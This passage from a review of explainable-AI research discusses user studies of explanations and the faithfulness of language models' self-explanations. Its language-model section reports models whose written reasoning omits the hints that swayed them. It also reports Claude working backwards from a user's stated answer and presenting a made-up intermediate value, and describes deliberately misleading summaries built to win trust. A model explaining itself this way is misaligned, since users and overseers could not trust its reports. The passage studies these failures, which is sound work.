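| Trust | They ask people, or count how often people follow the model | Loan officers say whether they would use the model |
| Simulatability | They ask people to predict the model's output | Officers guess what the model will decide about a new applicant |
| Error detection | They include cases that the model gets wrong | Officers review some mistaken refusals |
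| Decision quality | They compare people's final decisions with the right answers | Officers decide on 100 old loans whose outcomes the bank knows |

Researchers may describe success on any of these tasks as better understanding. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) suggest dividing understanding into six abilities: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. A person can have one without the others. For example, a loan officer who knows that the model refuses everyone with a missed payment can predict those refusals, but may not know which of them are mistakes.

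People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Speith and colleagues cite an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to explain how everyday objects work and found that they had overestimated their understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. But in a study of a university admissions model, Cheng and colleagues found that showing people the model's workings improved their measured understanding without raising their own rating of it.

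An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them understand the model. Suppose a loan officer working alone is right about 70 of 100 loans and the model is right about 80. Both are right about 58, only the model is right about 22, only the officer is right about 12, and both are wrong about 8. An explanation that persuaded the officer to follow the model every time would raise the officer's score from 70 to 80, even if its contents were invented. To score above 80, the officer has to recognise some of the 12 loans that the model gets wrong and the officer gets right. Following the model on those 12 would be overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

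### Complete and simplified explanations of a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested two parts of an explanation's accuracy separately. They call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. LIME's explanations are usually neither fully sound nor fully complete.

Their recommender searched 200,000 users of a music website for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's. It took artists these users had listened to, then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. Seventeen participants without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had chosen each song. Kulesza's group scored the participants' understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number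 of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

| Version | How it explained the choice of song | What else it included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Several of the real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence and a chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | Ten listeners and the confidence | Mostly among the lowest scores |
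| Sound but incomplete | Several of the real trees | Five listeners | Among the lowest scores |
| Complete but unsound | A tree with a single feature | The same as the first version | Second-best average, but the three lowest trust ratings |

People who received the fullest version understood the system best and thought the effort fairly worthwhile, although Kulesza's group had expected that version to overwhelm people and the medium one to do best. Soundness without completeness worked badly. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times each, compared with 3.3), and they looked less often at the chart of the whole process.

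Some readers noticed something wrong with the oversimplified version. One was puzzled that the explanations kept mentioning loudness but never energy. However, readers could not tell what kind of fault it was. People with the complete but unsound version rated it as slightly more sound than complete. Every participant assumed at some point that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although all had a full list of its inputs.

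Only four or five people saw each version, so these results are suggestive at best. The scoring also favoured the fuller versions, because someone who had seen only single-feature trees was unlikely to report that the system combined several features. Kulesza's group measured what people knew about the system but did not test whether that knowledge helped anyone correct its recommendations.

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

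Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured more precisely how much complexity makes explanations harder to use. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed a set of practice questions. Participants read rules for recommending either meals or medicines to aliens, a subject chosen because nobody has prior knowledge of it. A rule might recommend vegetables if the alien is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change whether a recommendation was correct.

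The table shows how much longer people took to answer a question correctly when the rules became more complex. Each range covers the results for meals and medicines.

| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more concept to work out | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not statistically significant |
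| Defining the concepts separately instead of writing them out in each rule | 8 to 13 seconds |

Length had statistically significant effects for only one of the two subjects, and the paper's text and table differ on which one. New concepts had a clear effect for both. Counting lines or features, as many XAI researchers do, therefore misses much of what makes an explanation hard to read. A refusal letter that mentions the applicant's "external risk estimate" may take the reader longer than one with a few extra lines about income and debts.

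The result in the last row is surprising because programmers and lawyers often define a term once to make a text easier to follow. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. A useful follow-up would test whether the result still holds when people use the same definitions for weeks.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed and took the time they needed. The practice questions had also screened out more than half of the recruits, so an ordinary reader might make more mistakes. Questions about changed circumstances took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and people got more of them wrong. This matters because a refused applicant usually wants the answer to that kind of question.

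### When people can see how the model works

The largest of these studies tested whether making a model simple and visible helps people use its predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the features and the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model varied.

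People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at predicting its outputs. Their average error was lower than everyone else's by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, which are large effects. (These figures, and those in the table below, are rough conversions of the reported test statistics.) But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden followed theirs, and both groups would have done better, on average, by copying the model's prediction. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely.

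The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see this weight corrected the mistake less than people who could not, although seeing it might be expected to help.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the mistake |
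|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse by about 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse by about 0.4 without the warning, no clear effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a warning about the odd combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. The third suggests that having people make an estimate before they see the model could also help. A bank could do both by asking officers for a provisional decision first and flagging applications unlike those the model was trained on.

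This result is a problem for Rudin's recommendation to use models that people can read, because the visible model was its own explanation and therefore perfectly faithful. But it does not show that readable models are useless for finding errors, since the researchers designed the misleading apartment by reading the weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. Somebody who studies a model before the bank uses it may benefit from seeing inside it, even if somebody working through a pile of applications does not.

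In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model and at estimating prices. This seems to contradict Kulesza's finding that fuller explanations worked best. The difference may be because Kulesza's participants spent up to two hours on a few songs, with a researcher asking them to explain each one, while participants in these experiments had to price a series of apartments for a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50. A full explanation may be worth giving only to people who have the time and a reason to study it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes another user study, in which the amount of information made no significant difference to how well people did their task.

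### Misleading summaries and empty reasons

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether an inaccurate explanation could win people's trust. They built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit a new crime. It used race and gender, the features that the 47 law students they surveyed most wanted it to avoid. It did not use previous time in jail or previous failures to appear in court, which the students most wanted it to use.

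They then summarized the model in three short sets of rules, each of which matched the model's output for at least 97% of defendants. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's real rules or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail record and failures to appear | Would deploy it |
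|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Summary with all four features | Included | Included | 10% |
| Summary with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Summary with only the features students wanted | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 9% and 88% is much too large to be due to chance. Like the postcode surrogate, the summaries could match the model's outputs without using the same features, because other features in the data vary with race. The students knew from the instructions that the summaries showed only correlations, but they were still misled.

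This is good evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. It does not show how often ordinary tools produce summaries like these, since Lakkaraju and Bastani made theirs misleading on purpose. They also let the six remaining students question the model interactively, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish that interaction works, but a regulator could reasonably demand it.

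An explanation may not need any content to increase trust. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the app's confidence.

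| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it worked | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The second row looks like an illusion of understanding, because the empty explanations added nothing to what people already knew. Nobody in the study could have understood the algorithm, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it. It showed everybody meals chosen in advance, so even its "real" explanations were fictional. With ten people in each group, the difference between eight and six is too small to mean anything, and the salad result is weak. The gap in trust between no explanation and an empty one is harder to dismiss. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare explanations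 with both empty ones and none, since otherwise they cannot tell whether an improvement came from the content.

Empty or false explanations do not always persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions. People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. People have opinions about pop songs but few about calorie algorithms, so a bad explanation may be most persuasive when readers have nothing to compare it with. Refused loan applicants know little about how lenders score people, so their position is probably closer to that of people judging a calorie algorithm.

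### What readers infer from what is missing

An explanation that is entirely true can also mislead people. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, reports a study of 200 British volunteers. It used simple models that predicted disease risk from up to seven measurements, including blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). All the explanations were exactly faithful. For each one, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation settled one statement but not the other, for which the correct answer was always "cannot infer".

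| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right that it did not settle the other statement |
|---|---|---|
| A chart of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | About 24% |
| The overall importance of each measurement | 68% | About 20% |
| A counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | 50% | About 27% |

Figures marked "about" are estimates from the study's regression results. Random guessing among the three answers would be correct a third of the time. For three of the four explanations, people did worse than that on the second statement, so they were drawing conclusions that the explanation did not support. Those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" also reported more confidence than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

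Theorists had worried about these particular mistakes. A chart of overall importance does not show whether raising a measurement raises or lowers the risk, but most participants thought they could tell from it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that feature attributions cannot guarantee a similar inference. A counterfactual mentions two measurements that would change the result if they were different. It does not show whether those two mattered most, but most participants thought it did. Sullivan had warned that a true counterfactual could mislead people in this way.

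Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also easier to misread. Their evidence is mixed. The two explanations that people understood best had the lowest scores in the last column, but four explanations are too few to establish a pattern, and each came with different statements, some of which may have been harder. People who understood more of what the explanations showed were neither better nor worse at recognising what the explanations left out. It is safer to conclude that understanding an explanation does little to stop people from reading too much into it.

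A bank could respond by stating what the explanation does not cover, for example "this letter does not show which factor mattered most". *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each provides what the other lacks. A counterfactual might come with a ranking of the features that mattered to that decision. The ranking would provide the missing information, but the reader would have two explanations to follow and might read too much into both.

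### Whether explanations improve decisions

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues pointed out that these improvements had appeared only when the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the person working with the AI. People can then improve just by deferring to the AI. Bansal's group therefore used AIs that were about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

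More recent work suggests that the effect depends on what the explanation adds. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two experiments in which an AI helped people to classify texts. When people tried to detect deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they judged whether texts were positive or negative, the explanations hardly helped because they contained little that people did not already know, such as that "excellent" is a positive word in a film review. Few people know which words indicate deception. The same analysis estimates that perfect use of the information in the texts could have improved accuracy by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other, so better explanations could have helped.

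The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and explanations did not change this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, updated August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the same studies, looking at whether participants had received feedback, meaning that they learned the right answer after each case. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between the combined performance and that of the better of the two alone.

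| Studies | Difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback (148 results) | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback (24 results) | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The first row shows that people who had explanations but no feedback would usually have done better to leave the decision to whichever was more accurate, the person or the AI. It doesn't show that explanations make decisions worse, because it doesn't compare these people with the same people working without explanations. If a loan officer improved from 70 to 78 with the help of a model that scores 80 alone, the result would count as negative.

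Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when an explained recommendation is reliable. This is plausible and fits the finding that a detailed explanation alone does not help people spot errors, but the evidence is limited. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none compared people who received it with people who did not. The studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, and the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. Berger and colleagues say that experiments that vary the feedback are needed to settle the question.

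A lender would find this remedy hard to apply. A borrower may take years to default, and the lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. By training on old loans, officers could learn which approvals to doubt, but they would learn little about mistaken refusals.

### Volunteers and experts

In the typical study that Berger and colleagues examined, people completed about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback. Paid volunteers have little reason to examine an explanation closely, and those paid a flat fee earn more per hour by finishing quickly. Lage and colleagues mention this as a possible reason their participants preferred explanations that took less time. People who use a model for several months may learn which of its explanations to distrust, but participants in a single session don't have that time.

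More seriously, researchers often remove the knowledge that experts would use. Lage's group invented aliens so that nobody could rely on experience. This was sensible for measuring how hard explanations are to read, but an experienced loan officer might reject an explanation because it conflicts with what they know about self-employed borrowers. Expertise could also make people overconfident, or lead them to reject a faithful explanation of a model that has found a real but unfamiliar pattern. Experiments with volunteers cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

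Many studies with experts are tiny. In *XALIGN* (October 2026), Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues presented a tool that shows rules, SHAP and LIME side by side for the same model, and evaluated it with three specialists. The specialists found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in XAI had trouble connecting the rules with the attributions. We know what these three people thought of the tool, but not whether they caught more errors with it. Lage and colleagues cite a more informative 2015 study, in which Bussone and colleagues tested clinical decision support systems. Very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to overreliance, while short or absent ones prevented overreliance but reduced trust.

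Volunteers are a better stand-in for loan applicants because most applicants also have no training in machine learning. But an applicant reading about their own refusal has much more at stake than a volunteer reading about an imaginary patient, and knows whether the details in the letter are correct. To find out whether refusal letters work, researchers would need to give different versions to real applicants, then record how many found errors in their files and how many succeeded when they applied again.

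## Language models: what they say about themselves and what their internals show

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Unlike the bank's network, it can write out reasons for its answers, usually fluently enough to send to an applicant unedited. People who trusted a diet app because it gave an empty reason would probably trust a page of well-organised prose even more. But a language model's training doesn't guarantee that the reasons it writes match the computation that produced its answers.

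Training first adjusts a language model to produce text that resembles human writing, and then to produce answers that people or other models score highly. Neither stage normally compares the model's explanations with what happened inside the network, and the scoring can favour the wrong explanation. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes tests of reward models, the programs that do much of this scoring, on maths and coding problems whose prompts leaked the answer. Solutions that started from the leaked answer and justified it afterwards often read more fluently than genuine working, and so scored higher.

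Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model to explain itself can change its answer. They also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced the answer. MYCIN could answer HOW questions from a record of the rules it had applied, but a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text.

### What Claude wrote about 36 + 59

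Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Their trace of the computation looked quite different. One path estimated the sum as near 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another path used the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to look up the last digit of the sum, 5. Together, these gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

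Claude's account describes a correct way to add, and Claude is right that the 6 and the 9 determine the last digit. But this is the method that schools teach, and Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to describe it by imitating explanations in its training data. Claude learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, as training strengthened whatever connections produced right answers.

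### How the tracing works

A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of the active units explains very little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this:

1. They train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers, which process the information held at each word. The imitation uses units called features, only a few of which are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.
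2. They run the model on one prompt and record every gap between the original and the imitation. Adding these gaps back in as "error nodes" makes the imitation's output on that prompt match exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight connecting the two. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as edges.
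4. They prune the graph, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. Then they group similar features by hand.
5. They alter features inside the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step showed that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, the correct year for the citation. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

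The method does not explain the attention layers, which move information from one word to another. The graph copies their behaviour from the original model, so it shows that information about 36 and 59 reached the place where Claude wrote the answer, but not why the attention layers moved it there. The graph also contains error nodes, which have no readable meaning.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

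Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This could be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the written steps to reach its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude sometimes does use them. Asked for the square root of 0.64, it worked from the square root of 64, as it had written. On a harder problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out that the final answer was 4. Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

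Tracing every answer this way would take far too long, so researchers usually plant a hint. They ask a question with and without the hint, and if the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues such as an expert's suggested answer and found that these swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts.

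In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models without this training may mention hints even less often, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models did.

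Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The share of decisive hints acknowledged in the reasoning depended on the hint and on the model, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
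|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These percentages vary between studies and with the method used to detect acknowledgment. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A language model judge found acknowledgment in 69.7% of all cases, while a combination of keyword searches and three other models found it in 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68% and 99%.

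Some of the apparent failures may also be due to chance. Models often give different answers to the same question, and Young asked each version only once. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only 650 of 5,976 answers. If 2% of the answers would have switched to the hinted option without the hint, that would explain about 120 of the 650 changes, and in those cases reasoning that didn't credit the hint would be accurate.

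The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the model's reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but that goes further than the evidence, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly everything. Still, a bank that showed applicants only the final answer would leave out the more informative part of the output.

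Training can widen the gap between how a model explains its answer and how it reached it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, the model learned to follow the hints but rarely mentioned them. Four modified training methods made it mention them much more often, so the omission is at least partly fixable.

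### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Hint tests have a limited future, because a model that ignores the hint gives researchers nothing to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead ask whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. The model under test might assess one patient for heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer about another patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

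NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, so NSG is 30%. A negative score means the explanations mislead.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases drawn from real datasets. Every model's explanations helped, with NSG ranging from 11% to 37%. NSG also varied widely by subject, with 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), also found that faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset, and concluded that people cannot generally trust self-explanations.

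Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 8% for most of the leading ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounds reasonable, and only the second answer shows that it did not determine the first.

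This test checks what an explanation implies about behaviour, not what it claims about the mechanism. Someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict that it answers 72 to 47 + 25, but they would have predicted 72 anyway. The explanation would therefore score about zero, neither helpful nor misleading, even though it misdescribes how Claude adds. The test suits a loan applicant who wants to know how the model would treat a changed application, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know how the model works.

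The predictors were also language models, which may extract more or less from an explanation than an applicant would. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

Larger models do not always explain themselves better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, 2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own answer. The larger models were much more likely to succeed. Mayne's group found a similar trend within the Qwen 3 family but none among the leading commercial models, and Young found almost no relation between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints. Size may help only until models reach a modest level of ability.

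### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

An explanation could help a predictor without drawing on any self-knowledge, since a sensible guess about what matters in heart disease would also help. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations raised NSG more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'.

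Mayne's group conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. If they do, that access contributes little, because explanations from other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain in every model family. Most of the benefit seems to come from general knowledge of how such questions are answered.

Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether the advantage exists. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in real conversations and test changes to the prompts to find its cause. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two misleading variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The researchers then trained models to predict the results of such experiments on themselves. The models learned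 to do this, but a different small model trained on the same data predicted the results equally well, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) found evidence to the contrary. It trained a model on explanations of how the model had behaved before the training, which also changed the model's behaviour slightly. The model's explanations could then match its new behaviour better than the old behaviour it had been trained to describe. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right.

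Training a model to explain itself in its own words is harder than training it to answer yes or no. When Karvonen's group tried training for explanations, the results helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) recommends checking even trained self-reports before acting on them, and warns that an unreliable one can be worse than none.

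### Checking each claim before the reader sees it

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of checking into the explanation itself. Its method, FAX, uses a language model to explain a different model, in this case one that plays a survival game called Crafter. The language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims, for example that the player made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron. FAX can then remove the iron from the game and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, FAX drops the claim or marks it as uncertain.

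To score the explanations, the researchers had another language model derive five predictions from each one, then ran the player to see how many came true. They tested 41 situations three times each.

| Method | Predictions that came true | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A dashboard of standard XAI outputs | 20% | 0.26 |
| A language model with no special procedure | 14% | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 18% | 0.96 |
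| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

The second row shows that fluency reveals little about faithfulness. The third suggests that asking a language model to reconsider its draft barely helps unless the model also runs tests. FAX has a built-in advantage, though, because it keeps claims that held up under changes to the game, and the scoring also changes the game, yet more than half of its predictions still failed.

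A bank could check its refusal letters in the same way, which would at least catch the one about "too many accounts open".

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that self-explanations could also serve as arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh. A loan officer could ask a language model for the case for and against a loan, then decide alone. The arguments need not describe the model's reasoning, because the model would not make the decision. This use would not help an applicant whom a model has already refused.

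### What a readable account of the internals costs

Researchers who study the internals, by contrast, start with an accurate record that nobody can read. Language models appear to represent more concepts than they have units, so they spread each concept over many units. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts. It rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a combination of a few features from a very large set, then reconstructs the original activity from those features. Transcoders, which the tracing method uses, instead predict a layer's output from its input, so researchers can follow one feature's effect on the next. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

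Ameisen and colleagues train their version to minimise

Σ (ŷ − y)² + λ Σ tanh(c · w · a)

The first sum is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the layer's real output y and the imitation ŷ. The second is a penalty for using features, where a is a feature's activity, w is the size of its effect, and c and λ are numbers the researchers choose. Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, an inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty and a strongly active one adds about λ.

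Suppose one feature can reproduce an output with a squared error of 4, and three features can reproduce it with an error of 0.01. If the penalty per feature, λ, is 1, the totals of error plus penalty are 5 and 3.01, so training favours three features. If λ is 3, the totals are 7 and 9.01, so training favours the single feature despite its larger error. LIME's formula has the same trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

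When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in a small 18-layer model with their best imitation, which had 10 million features, the resulting model chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly difficult, since the researchers left out any on which the original was more than 80% confident. Using more features improved the match but gave researchers more to label.

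Even after pruning, the graphs are hard to read, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and each covers only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also build a language model that is easier to read from the start, which is close to what Rudin recommends. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

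They then set the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

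1. Near the start of the network, one unit detects any quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

An even better demonstration came from a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this explanation, Gao's group predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, a mistake nobody had noticed. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

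Making language models readable reduces their accuracy, unlike in consumer credit, where readable models lose little or none. For a network of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider such models very inefficient and unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

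Two lines of work may extend the approach. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can state and test the meaning of many of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. Gao's group have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two, so that people could read the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. Their results are preliminary. If the method works, the sparse model will be a surrogate, so researchers will have to check how closely it follows the original.

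### How faithful these accounts are

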